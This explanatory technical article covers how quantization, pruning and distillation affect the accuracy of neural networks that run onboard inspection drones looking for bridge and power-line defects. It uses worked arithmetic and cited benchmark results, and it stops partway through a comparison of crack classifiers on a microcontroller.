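# Compressed neural networks on inspection drones: accuracy losses, silent errors and field testing

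## How drones inspect structures and why the network runs on board

An inspection drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that photographs bridges, power lines, buildings or solar plants so that engineers can judge their condition without climbing them. A neural network, a program trained on labeled images, can then search the photographs for damage. Some drones now carry a computer that runs the trained network during the flight, which engineers call onboard inference. Because that computer is small, developers usually compress the network first, most often by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 (quantization). The compressed network is smaller and faster, but it gives a different answer from the original on some images. How much that matters depends on which defects the structure's owner needs to find and on what happens to each photograph after the network processes it.

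Transportation agencies in all 50 US states use drones, according to the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA's) *UAS 2.0*, a program page from March 2026. Inspectors look for cracks, spalling (places where the surface has broken away) and exposed reinforcing steel on concrete bridges, and mainly for corrosion on steel bridges. In a pilot project for the Iowa Department of Transportation, engineers found cracks only roughly 0.1 to 0.3 mm wide on a new bridge deck (Institute for Transportation, *Demonstrating the Use of Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (Drones) Capabilities and Data*, 2025). Most were visible only in shadow or after someone had poured water on the concrete.

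Power lines have a longer list of faults. Commercial UAV News' *Challenges and Solutions in Training AI Models for Power Line Inspections* counts about 60 to 70 kinds, including broken conductor strands, missing glass insulators and rust on the tower. Insulators, which keep the live wire electrically separate from the tower, get dirty or break after years outdoors. Riss, Krátký and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV*, point out that inspecting them costs far less than an outage. A failed hook on a California transmission line started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* links the failure to inadequate inspection.

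The drone's main instrument is an ordinary high-resolution camera. Utilities add thermal cameras, which show overheating parts, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, describes using all three in *Beyond the Horizon*. The drone also records its position so that an engineer can trace a photograph to a particular pier or tower.

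On a US bridge, the person using the drone's output is typically an inspector, who has to assign a condition state to each element. In a Wisconsin DOT example based on drone photographs of one concrete pier, the cracking is rated "good" because the cracks are sealed or narrower than 0.012 inch (about 0.3 mm). FHWA reports that drone images of the Ticonic Bridge let an inspector identify spalling and loose concrete under the deck at close range. At a utility, the findings go into the asset management system and then into work orders.

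Drone inspections can produce a great deal of data. The Iowa team spent more than three hours manually flying a drone 4.6 m above a section of deck about 350 m long, and took about 5,300 photographs. A workstation needed some 45 hours to stitch the photographs into maps, and people then searched for cracks by eye. Lysyi, Sachenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* that surveys of solar plants produce tens of thousands of frames. At remote sites, an ordinary wireless link often cannot carry the full-quality stream.

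### Three ways to divide the work

*From Pixels to Semantics* (Farahani, Hossein Motlagh and colleagues, 2026) sorts inspection systems by where they analyze images and how much information they extract from them.

In the oldest arrangement, the drone transmits everything it records, along with position and motion data, to a server on the ground or in the cloud, which finds the defects and produces the report. Because the drone discards nothing, an engineer can analyze the same images again later with a better neural network. The drawbacks are the volume of data, the wait for results and the dependence on a good connection. Many operators avoid the radio link by analyzing the images after landing, which Idaho National Laboratory describes as ordinary utility practice.

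The second arrangement puts a detector on the aircraft, usually one from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of fast networks that draw boxes around objects. The drone sends the image regions inside the boxes, with their coordinates, and can discard the rest of the frame, including any defect the detector missed. Lysyi and colleagues go further and send a compact record for each defect, containing its class, a confidence score and its outline in geographic coordinates. This cut the data sent from the air by 60 to 70%. Their software also merges the many duplicate reports of the same fault that overlapping photographs produce.

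Farahani and colleagues' third arrangement adds a small vision-language model, a network that takes in an image and writes text about it. The drone can then send a written finding with a location, such as "rust near the connection", and in principle need not send the picture. Their example is SmolVLM-256, which has 256 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Given an image of a bridge bearing, the model as downloaded produced the text "the concrete is gray and the metal is black." After further training on bridge images, its output described the surface texture and noted no visible cracks or pitting.

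That sentence is better, but it is hard to know how often such sentences are right. The team trained SmolVLM on captions written by another AI model, GPT-4o, and the article shows sample descriptions without scoring them. Farahani and colleagues warn that these models can invent details. Their detector locates bridge components such as bearings and gusset plates (the steel plates that join beams), not damage. The experiment is therefore good evidence about speed and energy, but it gives little evidence of how many defects such a system would find.

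The usual argument for onboard inference is limited bandwidth. *Deep Learning Models for UAV-Assisted Bridge Inspection* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adds that a radio link can fail or come under attack, while a short list of results is quick to send. This argument is weaker for routine work, because if an inspector will assess the bridge next week, the drone can save every image at full quality on a memory card.

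A drone that runs the network on board can change its flight in response to what it detects, which it could not do if it only saved images to a memory card. When the detector of Lysyi and colleagues returns a low-confidence result on a small target, the drone re-aims its camera and takes another picture. The drone built by Riss and colleagues circles a transmission tower without a map of it, detects the insulators as it goes, and works out where to fly for close-up photographs. In simulation, with eight close-up positions to visit, this single flight took about 24% less time than one flight to map the tower and another to photograph it. Both systems need the network's answer within seconds, and this seems to be the stronger reason for carrying the computer.

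### What the network reports, and how engineers score it

Drones mostly use three kinds of network for this work. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, such as "crack" or "no crack". A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so its output traces the shape of the crack. In *Developing an Efficient Real-Time Terrestrial Infrastructure Inspection System Using Autonomous Drones*, Manka ran a segmentation network on a low-power onboard processor so that the drone could follow a fault along the structure. Segmentation takes more preparation because somebody has to mark the training images pixel by pixel.

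To score any of them, engineers compare the network's answers with the truth and count. Suppose a drone takes 1,000 photographs, of which 50 show a crack, and a classifier gives the following answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Network reports a crack | Network reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph shows a crack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Photograph shows no crack | 20 | 930 | 950 |
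| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real defects that the network reports, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The other 20 reports are false alarms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20 + 10), or 0.73.

F1 gives a missed crack and a false alarm equal weight. A network with the same 40 correct reports but 20 misses and only 10 false alarms would also score 0.73, although most bridge owners would much prefer the network in the table. An inspector can dismiss a false alarm by looking at a photograph for a few seconds, but a missed crack may stay missed until the next inspection. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide. It is 97% in the table, and a network that never reported anything would reach 95%.

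Scoring a detector also requires a rule for when a box counts as correct, because a box can be only roughly in the right place. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common convention accepts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The number of correct boxes also depends on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software ignores a box. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarizes the precision-recall curve as one number for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that number over all classes.

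mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the stricter mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. When Phan and colleagues compared 23 YOLO detectors on photographs of bridge components, mAP@50 ranged from 0.790 to 0.872, but mAP@50:95 was only 0.401 to 0.475. An inspector cannot tell from a detector's mAP what share of the cracks it will report, because mAP summarizes performance over all confidence thresholds and an operator flies with only one.

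### The computers that fly

Weight and electricity limit what a drone can carry, and the available computers fall into classes that differ enormously in memory.

A microcontroller is a single chip with a processor and a little memory, and small drones use one to stay level. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026), a review of drones under 50 g, lists the common STM32F4 with 192 kB of memory and a power draw of 100 mW. Newer microcontrollers include an accelerator, a circuit for running neural networks. The STM32N6 has 4.2 MB of memory, and STMicroelectronics' *The first high-performance STM32 MCU with AI acceleration* rates its accelerator at 600 billion operations per second and 3 trillion operations per second per watt, which implies about 0.2 W at full speed.

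Dedicated AI chips do more arithmetic per milliwatt by spreading it over many small cores. The GAP8, which researchers fly on palm-sized drones, has eight such cores and 512 kB of memory and draws 86 mW. Navion, a more specialized chip, uses 24 mW and can only estimate the drone's own movement from camera images.

Larger inspection drones carry an NVIDIA Jetson module, a small computer with a graphics processor. The distributor Macnica's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX and Orin Nano* lists the Orin Nano with 4 or 8 GB of memory and a power range of 7 to 25 W, and the Orin NX with 8 or 16 GB and 10 to 40 W. The drone manufacturer DJI sells an onboard computer, the Manifold 3, which contains a Jetson Orin NX according to DroneDJ's *This tiny module gives DJI drones a major brain upgrade*. Customers can install other companies' software on it to inspect power grids, rivers and pipelines.

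| Computer | Class | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F4 | microcontroller | 192 kB | about 0.1 W |
| STM32N6 | microcontroller with AI circuit | 4.2 MB | about 0.2 W (AI circuit only) |
| GAP8 | dedicated AI chip | 512 kB | 0.086 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano | module | 4 or 8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Jetson Orin NX | module | 8 or 16 GB | 10–40 W |
| DJI Manifold 3 | module in a housing, 120 g | 16 GB | 33 W (rated) |

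DJI advertises up to 100 trillion operations a second for the Manifold 3, but according to a footnote, that figure is for 8-bit integers and a "sparse" model, one in which many of the numbers are zero. A network that still uses 32-bit numbers will run well below the advertised speed.

The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of module. Phan and colleagues ran four of their detectors on a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker board than the Orin models. The small YOLOv8n processed 58 images a second with an mAP@50 of 0.803. The most accurate detector in the benchmark, YOLOv6m6, reached 0.872 but processed only 1.2 images a second.

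### Delay on large drones, power and memory on small ones

Farahani and colleagues measured the energy used by onboard inference on a Jetson Orin with 16 GB of memory and compared it with the battery capacity of a DJI M210 V2, a mid-sized inspection drone. The battery holds 349.2 Wh and lasts 24 minutes, so the drone draws about 870 W on average, nearly all of it to stay in the air.

The test case was ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, or 300 frames. The detector, YOLO26M, takes about 0.14 s per frame, so it needs 42 s for the whole sequence. The computing uses 0.03% of the battery, but if the drone hovers while it waits for the result, the motors use about 10 Wh, or 3% of the battery, a hundred times as much as the computer. The vision-language model takes 2.8 s per frame, so it needs nearly 14 minutes for the same video. Its computing uses only 0.6% of the battery, but hovering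 for that long would use 58%.

Hovering until the software has processed every frame would be impractical. The drone can fly on while the frames queue, but the results then arrive after it has left the spot, when it can no longer easily turn back for a second look. The software can also skip frames, which loses little when neighboring frames are nearly identical. The Iowa pilots kept their drone below 0.9 m/s over the bridge deck. At that speed, the drone moves at most 13 cm while the detector processes one frame, and up to 2.5 m while the vision-language model describes one.

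Farahani and colleagues therefore recommend running the detector on the stream and calling the language model only for the regions or key frames the detector selects. If ten of the 300 frames qualified, the total time would be about 70 s instead of 14 minutes. On an aircraft like this one, the main drawback of onboard inference is delay, so the main benefit of compression is a shorter wait, and the electricity it saves is negligible.

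Drones under 50 g, which Zango and Lan consider for industrial inspection among other uses, have only a few watts for the whole aircraft. Of that, 5 to 15% is available for the electronics, around 100 to 200 mW. The lowest-power Jetson setting in the table above would use more than the entire drone. Even a suitable chip adds weight, which shortens the flight. A 4.4 g expansion board with a GAP8 raises the electronic power consumption of the 27 g Crazyflie, a common research drone, by about 1.5%, but its weight cuts flight time by about 22%, from roughly 440 s to 340 s.

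Memory is the other limit. YOLOv8n has 3 million parameters, which take up 12 MB at 32 bits each and 3 MB at 8 bits. A 16 GB Jetson could hold more than a thousand copies of either version. The 8-bit version would just fit in the STM32N6's 4.2 MB, leaving little space for the intermediate results of the calculation. Neither version fits in the GAP8's 512 kB, so a developer who wants a detector on that chip has to start with a much smaller network and quantize that too.

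## How compression changes a network's calculations

Quantization converts almost every number in a network from FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format in which developers usually train networks, to INT8, a less precise 8-bit integer format. Some of these numbers are weights, the learned parameters, which stay the same for every photograph. The others are activations, the intermediate results that the network computes from each photograph. An activation might measure how strongly a small patch of concrete resembles a thin dark line. Each layer multiplies activations by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sums to the next layer.

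*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of the energy a running network uses to multiplying numbers and moving them in and out of memory. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for the multiplications by a factor of 16.

### Turning a real number into one of 256 integers

An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so the software has to decide which stretch of the real numbers those values will cover. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, described the scheme on which later guides build. It has five steps:

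1. Choose a range, from min to max, that includes zero.
2. Compute the scale S, which is the step between neighboring values: S = (max − min) / 255.
3. Compute the zero point Z, the integer that will stand for the real number 0: Z = round(−min / S).
4. Quantize each real number r: q = clip(round(r / S) + Z), where "clip" replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 255 with 255.
5. To recover an approximate real value, reverse the mapping: r′ = S × (q − Z).

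With a range of −2 to 4, for example, S is 6/255, or about 0.0235, and Z is 85, so the integer 85 stands for exactly zero. Zero needs an exact representation because it occurs so often. Networks pad the borders of an image with zeros, and ReLU, a common function between layers, turns every negative activation into zero.

Suppose the activations in one layer run from 0 to 6 and a faint crack produces an activation of 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The step is again 0.0235 and Z is 0. Dividing 0.1 by 0.0235 gives 4.25, which rounds to 4, so the processor uses 4 × 0.0235, or about 0.094. That is 6% too low, an error that will rarely matter.

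Suppose instead that one sample photograph contains a glint of sunlight on wet steel that produces an activation of 60, and the software widens the range to 0–60. The step grows to 0.235. The response to the crack, 0.1, is now 0.43 of a step, so it rounds to 0 and is lost. Every activation below about 0.118, half a step, also rounds to 0, and one of 0.12 rounds up to 0.235, nearly double its original value.

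Rounding errors often do little harm because a layer adds up many products, and upward errors partly cancel downward ones. But activations smaller than half a rounding step all round down to zero, so their errors don't cancel. A hairline crack that produces only weak activations along its whole length could therefore vanish entirely.

### Multiplying and adding in integers

The weights go through the same steps, usually with a range symmetric about zero, so Z is 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127. Nagel and colleagues recommend this because a nonzero Z for the weights would add a term that the processor must recompute for every image.

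In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, the step is 1/127, or 0.0079, so a weight of 0.8 becomes 102. The processor multiplies it by the crack's activation, 4, and adds the result, 408, to the products from the other inputs in a 32-bit register. A single product can be as large as 255 × 127 = 32,385, so a signed 16-bit register, which stops at 32,767, could overflow on the second one. The bias also stays in 32 bits because it is added to many outputs, and an error in it would push all of them in the same direction.

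The next layer expects 8-bit inputs, so the processor has to shrink the sum. It multiplies the sum by a constant,

M = (S of the input × S of the weights) / S of the output,

then rounds and clips the result. If the output range is also 0 to 6, M equals 0.0079. With no other inputs, 408 × 0.0079 is 3.2, which rounds to 3 and stands for 0.071. The exact answer was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so after a single layer the response is 12% too weak. The 32-bit sum itself is exact, and Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, locates the differences between processors in the rescaling step. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so errors can accumulate through the dozens of layers in a typical detector.

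### Choosing the range

Software can read the range of the weights directly from the file. The activations depend on the photograph, so the developer runs sample images through the FP32 network, records each layer's activations and derives a range from them. This procedure, called range calibration, is unrelated to confidence calibration, which concerns how closely a network's confidence scores match how often it is right.

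A wider range makes the steps larger and the rounding coarser, but a narrow range clips every activation outside it to the nearest end. The simplest method uses the minimum and maximum activations from the sample images, so a single glint can set the range. Percentile methods leave out the most extreme values when setting the range. A 99.99th-percentile range, for example, leaves out the largest 100 of a million activations. In the crack example, the range might stay near 0 to 6, the glint would be clipped from 60 to 6, and the crack would keep its 0.094. Entropy calibration tries many ranges and selects the one whose 8-bit values lose the least information about the original distribution.

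Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) compared these methods on 19 networks in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*. Inception v4, a classifier that gets 79.71% of test images right in FP32, dropped to 0.12% when its activation ranges extended to the maximum, while an otherwise identical version with ranges ending at the 99.99th percentile got 79.63%. Three detectors did better with the full range. RetinaNet lost 0.4 points of mAP (on a scale of 0 to 100) with the full range and 4 points with a range ending at the 99.9th percentile. The strongest activations of these detectors apparently carry information that the network needs.

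A common compromise is to keep a running average of the minimum and maximum of each batch of sample images, so that one odd batch cannot set the range. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (Krishnamoorthi, 2018) used this method successfully for several image classifiers, but it worked badly for a small aerial detector that looks for people. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), the floating-point detector had an average precision of 0.702. The INT8 version had 0.694 with a minimum-maximum range, but only 0.361 with the moving average, which was the software library's default. An average of maxima is lower than the largest of them, so the moving average probably cut off strong responses that the detector relied on. The conversion produced no warning, and the two INT8 versions had identical weights.

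Entropy calibration performed well in most of the tests by Wu and colleagues, but it can fail. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) reports a test of it on a classifier for the DLA, a fixed-function accelerator in some NVIDIA chips. Accuracy was only 75%, about 20 points below FP32, because the method chose too narrow a range. Calibrating to the 99.99th percentile worked best, since the few values it clipped were brief spikes that carried no information about the class.

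Whether the extreme activations matter therefore depends on the network and cannot be determined from the range alone. Wu and colleagues advise trying maximum, entropy and two percentile calibrations and keeping whichever gives the best accuracy. Calibrating a range needs no labels, but comparing accuracy does, so a developer without labeled photographs of defects cannot tell a good range from one that badly reduces accuracy.

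### The sample images

Estimates of how many images the software needs vary but are all modest. Nagel and colleagues consider 500 to 1,000 unlabeled images sufficient. *Lightweight Object Detection Using Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Emergency Response in Aerial Imagery* (2025) used 100 images to quantize a detector, shrinking it from 22.5 MB to 6.4 MB.

The number of calibration images had larger effects in experiments with 4-bit numbers. *PTQ4SAM3* (2026) tests how precisely a large segmentation model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations finds the object that a phrase describes. The model's precision rose from 65.4% with 8 calibration images to 70.2% with 32 and 72.5% with 1,024. In *Nonlinear Bipolar Compensation* (2026), going from 32 to 1,024 images raised the accuracy of one 4-bit classifier by 4.4 points and that of another by only 0.3. An 8-bit detector rounds numbers much less coarsely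 and should be less sensitive to the number of images, but the difference between the two classifiers shows that sensitivity also depends on the network.

The content of the calibration images probably matters more than their number. A tool described in *Efficient AI Model Deployment Using Quantization Analysis Tool* (2026) calibrates on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, animals and scenes. A network for bridge inspection processes close-up images of gray concrete. If ImageNet photographs produce stronger responses in a layer than concrete does, the range set for that layer will be too wide, and its weak responses to faint cracks will round to zero. If they produce weaker responses, the software will clip the layer's strongest responses to concrete.

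The obvious remedy is supported more by arithmetic than by experiments. It is to calibrate on photographs from the structures the drone will inspect, including awkward ones with glare, shadow and wet surfaces. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) supports a similar approach for language models, picking samples that together trigger as many of the unusually strong channels as possible, even if the set is not typical. With a minimum-maximum range, however, every extreme image also widens the step for all the ordinary ones. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, calibrated YOLO detectors on a mixture of clean and artificially degraded images. They found no consistent gain in robustness over clean images alone, although some larger models did better under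 certain kinds of noise.

### One scale per tensor or one per channel

A layer's weights form a tensor, an array of numbers. Each output channel has its own set of weights in the tensor and detects its own pattern. The simplest software uses one scale for the whole tensor, but Jacob and colleagues observed that the weight ranges of channels in one layer can differ by a factor of more than 100. If the largest channel's weights run from −1 to 1, the step is 0.0079, so a channel whose weights run from −0.01 to 0.01 has only three values available: −0.0079, 0 and 0.0079.

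Krishnamoorthi quantized MobileNet v1, a small classifier that developers often use on phones and drones. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, when each layer had a single scale and zero point for its weights, but only to 70.3% when each channel had its own scale. Wu and colleagues quantized the weights of a differently trained copy of the same network with one scale per layer and lost 5 percentage points. The damage therefore depends on the trained weights as well as the network's design, so a developer has to measure it for each trained network.

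For processors that cannot use per-channel scales, Nagel and colleagues describe a workaround called cross-layer equalization. It scales up a channel's small weights by a factor and divides the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor. This makes the channels' weight ranges similar while leaving the network's FP32 output practically unchanged. It raised MobileNetV2's INT8 accuracy from 0.12% to 69.91%, compared with 71.72% in FP32.

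Giving each activation channel its own scale would take much more computation, because a layer adds up products from all its input channels and the processor can only add integers directly if they share a scale. Activations therefore usually have one scale per tensor. A channel that responds to glare then sets the step for a channel that responds to cracks, so per-channel weight scales do not help with the faint crack in the example.

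*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same conflict, in which an INT8 detector returned no detections. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, put box coordinates and confidence scores into one output tensor. In an image 640 pixels wide, coordinates can reach 640, while scores never exceed 1. Using one scale for both gives a step of about 2.5, so every score rounds to 0. Better sample images cannot fix this, because the coordinates need that range. A developer would have to give the scores their own tensor or keep this part of the calculation in floating point.

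### Dynamic quantization, PTQ and QAT

Developers choose among three main methods, which differ mostly in when the software settles the activation ranges.

In dynamic quantization, the software converts the weights in advance and computes the activation ranges from each image during inference. *VS-Quant* (2021) contrasts this with static ranges, which the software fixes beforehand. Dynamic quantization needs no sample images or training, and a glint in one photograph cannot affect the range for the next, though it may still cause a faint crack in the same photograph to round to zero. The processor also has to recompute the ranges for every frame.

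Results for dynamic quantization need to be checked against the converted file. Zhang, Martinez-Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Quantization Techniques for On-Device Vision-based Crack Detection*, converted a crack classifier with TensorFlow's dynamic option and found hardly any change in accuracy. The converted network took up 877,596 bytes on the microcontroller, compared with 877,608 for the original, and its weights were still in FP32, so the software had apparently not quantized anything.

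Post-training quantization (PTQ) fixes all the ranges before the drone takes off. The developer exports the trained network to an exchange format, runs the sample images through it, lets the software compute the scales and zero points, and saves the INT8 file. No step involves retraining. If the result is poor, some repairs also need no labels. One is bias correction. Quantization often shifts a layer's average output, so the software measures the shift and subtracts it from the bias.

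Quantization-aware training (QAT) lets the network adapt to the rounding. The developer usually starts from the trained FP32 network and inserts "fake quantization" steps, which quantize each number and immediately convert it back to FP32. The network then computes with rounded values, and further training adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting errors.

Training works by asking how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, a quantity called the gradient. Rounding breaks this. Its output is flat between steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and at the steps it does not exist. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. On the way back through the network, the software pretends that rounding changed nothing:

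gradient of r′ with respect to r = 1 if r lies between min and max, and 0 otherwise.

The software also keeps an FP32 copy of every weight and applies the small updates to that copy. With a step of 1/127, a weight of 0.805 becomes the integer 102. After five updates of −0.001 the integer is still 102, but a sixth brings the copy to 0.799 and the integer drops to 101. Without the copy, rounding would erase each update.

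| Method | Source of the activation ranges | Data needed to quantize | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic quantization | each image, during the flight | none | one conversion |
| PTQ | sample images, before the flight | about 100 to 1,000 unlabeled images | a conversion and a comparison of range methods |
| QAT | training | labeled training images | a further training run |

QAT usually keeps more accuracy than PTQ, but it needs the training images, labels and original training code, which a company that bought its network from a supplier may not have. Wu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for about 10% of the original training schedule, with a learning rate (the size of each update) that starts at 1% of the original one. Fine-tuning doesn't always make up for a bad starting range. When they fine-tuned Inception v4 with its activation ranges fixed at the maximum, accuracy recovered to only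 68.38%, compared with 80.14% when they started from a good range.

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), QAT on fewer than 1,000 substitute images reduced the accuracy of vision-language models by up to 4%. Using many more images brought little further gain and risked fitting the model to the substitute images at the expense of what it had learned before. *Enhancing Quantization-Aware Training on Edge Devices via Relative Entropy Coreset Selection* (Tong, Yuan and Hu, 2025) selects the training images on which the quantized and FP32 networks disagree most. A 2-bit classifier trained on 1% of the data chosen this way reached 56.4% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for a random selection and 72.6% for the FP32 network.

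Luo, Fogarasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Aware Training for Efficient Object Detection on FPGAs* that even with QAT, quantization errors affect small objects more than large ones. They added a training penalty that weights errors on small objects more heavily and tested it on birds at airports and buildings in aerial photographs. Many defects are also small in drone photographs.

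### Fewer than 8 bits, and mixed precision

Removing one bit halves the number of available values. Four bits give 16 values, so a range of 0 to 6 has a step of 0.4. Every activation below 0.2 then rounds to zero, and the faint crack is lost even without a glint.

PTQ often fails with 4-bit weights. In Nagel and colleagues' tests, the detector EfficientDet-D1 scored 40.08 mAP in FP32 and 38.29 with 8-bit weights and activations. With 4-bit weights and one scale per tensor, it scored 0.31, and separate scales for each channel raised that to 35.08. Better rounding also helps. Rounding each weight to the nearest value minimizes the error in that weight, but not necessarily the error in the sum that the layer computes. AdaRound, which Nagel and colleagues recommend, uses unlabeled images to decide whether to round each weight up or down. It raised the accuracy of a classifier with 4-bit weights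 from 24% to 69%.

Krishnamoorthi found that 4-bit activations reduce accuracy more than 4-bit weights, even after QAT. ResNet-50 reached 73.2% accuracy with 4-bit weights and 58% with 4-bit activations, compared with 75.2% in FP32. His explanation is that the error in a weight is the same for every image, so training can compensate for it, while the error in an activation changes from image to image.

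Binary networks are the extreme case, using one bit or little more for each number, so the processor can replace multiplication with simple logic operations. Aksoy, Bekman and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Effects of Artificial Neural Networks for Embedded Edge-Computing Applications*, note that such networks generally have to be slightly larger to compensate.

FP16, the 16-bit floating-point format, is the cautious alternative. Each FP16 number has its own exponent, so 0.1 and 60 both keep about three significant digits, and the software needs no range calibration. The network can therefore still represent the faint crack next to the glint. FP16 is slower than INT8, however. For one generation of NVIDIA graphics processors, Wu and colleagues list a throughput 8 times that of FP32 for FP16 and 16 times for INT8.

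Mixing number formats within a network is often the easiest way to repair a bad INT8 conversion. Wu and colleagues quantized one layer at a time and ranked the layers by how much accuracy was lost. INT8 conversion had reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet b0, a small classifier with 82 quantized layers, from 76.85% to 72.06%. Returning the 10 most sensitive layers to floating point raised it to 76.35%. MobileNet v1 needed only 2 of its 28 layers in floating point. The method fails when the accuracy loss is spread evenly across layers. BERT, a language network, needed 141 of its 244 layers in floating point.

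### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little. A developer can set individual weights to zero, which produces the kind of "sparse" model on which DJI bases its advertised speed for the Manifold 3. Zeroing weights saves no time on a processor that cannot skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole channels and leaves an ordinary network with fewer multiplications, so any processor runs it faster.

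Channel pruning usually scores every channel by some measure of importance, removes the lowest-scoring ones and retrains the rest. *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) reports that this removed over 73% of the parameters of YOLOv8m, a mid-sized detector, for use on aerial images. Retraining with distillation then recovered part of the lost accuracy, leaving a slight drop.

Quantization slightly changes nearly every number by rounding it, while pruning deletes some channels and leaves the rest precise. If pruning uses an importance score averaged over the training images, a channel that responds only to a rare defect may score low because it is rarely active.

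### Distillation and smaller networks

In distillation, a large network, the teacher, helps to train a small one, the student. An ordinary label contains only the right class. The teacher's output also shows which wrong classes were plausible. Suppose that a teacher gives a photograph raw scores of 4 for "crack", 2 for "stain" and 0 for "clean". The standard conversion to probabilities gives 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing the raw scores by a "temperature" of 2 first gives 67%, 24% and 9%. These softened probabilities tell the student that this crack looked rather like a stain, and the training penalizes it for departing from them:

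loss = −sum over classes of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability).

Detectors are harder to distill because the student has to learn where the object is as well as what it is. Many methods therefore also compare the student's intermediate layers with the teacher's. *DTKDP* (2026), which deals with ship detection in radar images, notes that a direct comparison is difficult when the student is a pruned network, because its layers no longer match the teacher's in shape.

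In *Improving Lightweight Weed Detection via Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation from the much larger YOLO11x raised the mAP@50 of the small detector YOLO11n by up to 2.5 points without increasing its size or running time. The gain was larger for some weeds that resemble one another. Distillation can also be combined with QAT, as Tong and colleagues did, using the FP32 network as the teacher of its own quantized version. The student can copy the teacher's mistakes, so it may also miss defects that the teacher misses.

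Distillation improves a small network, but the network is still small. A network with fewer channels can represent fewer patterns at once, and this loss of capacity is separate from any rounding error. Jacob and colleagues measured both in one detector:

| Version | mAP in floating point | mAP in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full width | 22.1 | 21.7 |
| Half the channels | 16.7 | 16.6 |

Halving the network's width lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, while quantization lowered it by at most 0.4. Developers accept the larger loss because the narrower network is faster. On the slower of two phone processors, the half-width network took 270 ms per image in floating point, while the full-width network took 687 ms in 8 bits.

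Small networks also tend to tolerate quantization less well, as Krishnamoorthi found when he compared MobileNets with larger classifiers. A drone with a tiny chip may therefore need a network that loses accuracy once because it is small and again when the developer quantizes it. A developer could accurately report that quantization costs the half-width detector only 0.1 points, even though the quantized detector scores 5.5 points below the full-width network in floating point.

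## Measured accuracy losses on inspection tasks

Published accuracy losses on inspection images range from a third of a percentage point to almost 17 points. Both extremes come from small classifiers that detect cracks in concrete. Surprisingly, the network with the smallest loss uses 2-bit numbers and the one with the largest uses 8-bit numbers. Differences in quantization method and in the difficulty of the photographs probably explain much of the gap.

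### Two crack classifiers on a microcontroller

Zhang and colleagues made the fullest comparison of compression methods on inspection images, using MobileNetV1 with a quarter of its usual channels and MobileNetV2 with half. In an earlier comparison of 14 small networks, MobileNetV1 ranked first for crack detection, and post-training quantization (PTQ) reduced accuracy by about 10%.

The photographs come from SDNET2018, a public collection of more than 56,000 images of concrete bridge decks, walls and pavements, with shadows, stains, holes and rough surfaces. The camera was only 0.5 m from the concrete, whereas the Iowa pilots flew 4.6 m above their deck. About 15% of the collection shows cracks. Zhang and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 16,800 images and kept 1,680 for testing, so half of their test images show a crack, far more than a real structure would produce.

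They trained each network in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most common machine-learning frameworks, and quantized each version in the framework used to train it. For a third toolchain, they exported the PyTorch network to ONNX, an exchange format, and quantized it there. Conversion software then turned the files into C code for an STM32H7, a microcontroller with 2 MB of permanent storage and 1.4 MB of working memory. Each F1 score below is the mean of the scores for cracked and clean concrete.

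| Network and toolchain | FP32 | INT8, PTQ | INT8, QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1, TensorFlow | 0.8285 | 0.6843 | 0.8206 |
| MobileNetV1, PyTorch | 0.8482 | 0.7953 | 0.8114 |
| MobileNetV1, PyTorch and ONNX | 0.8482 | 0.7682 | – |
| MobileNetV2, TensorFlow | 0.8001 | 0.7295 | 0.8137 |
| MobileNetV2, PyTorch | 0.8161 | 0.6486 | 0.8376 |
| MobileNetV2, PyTorch and ONNX | 0.8161 | 0.7403 | – |

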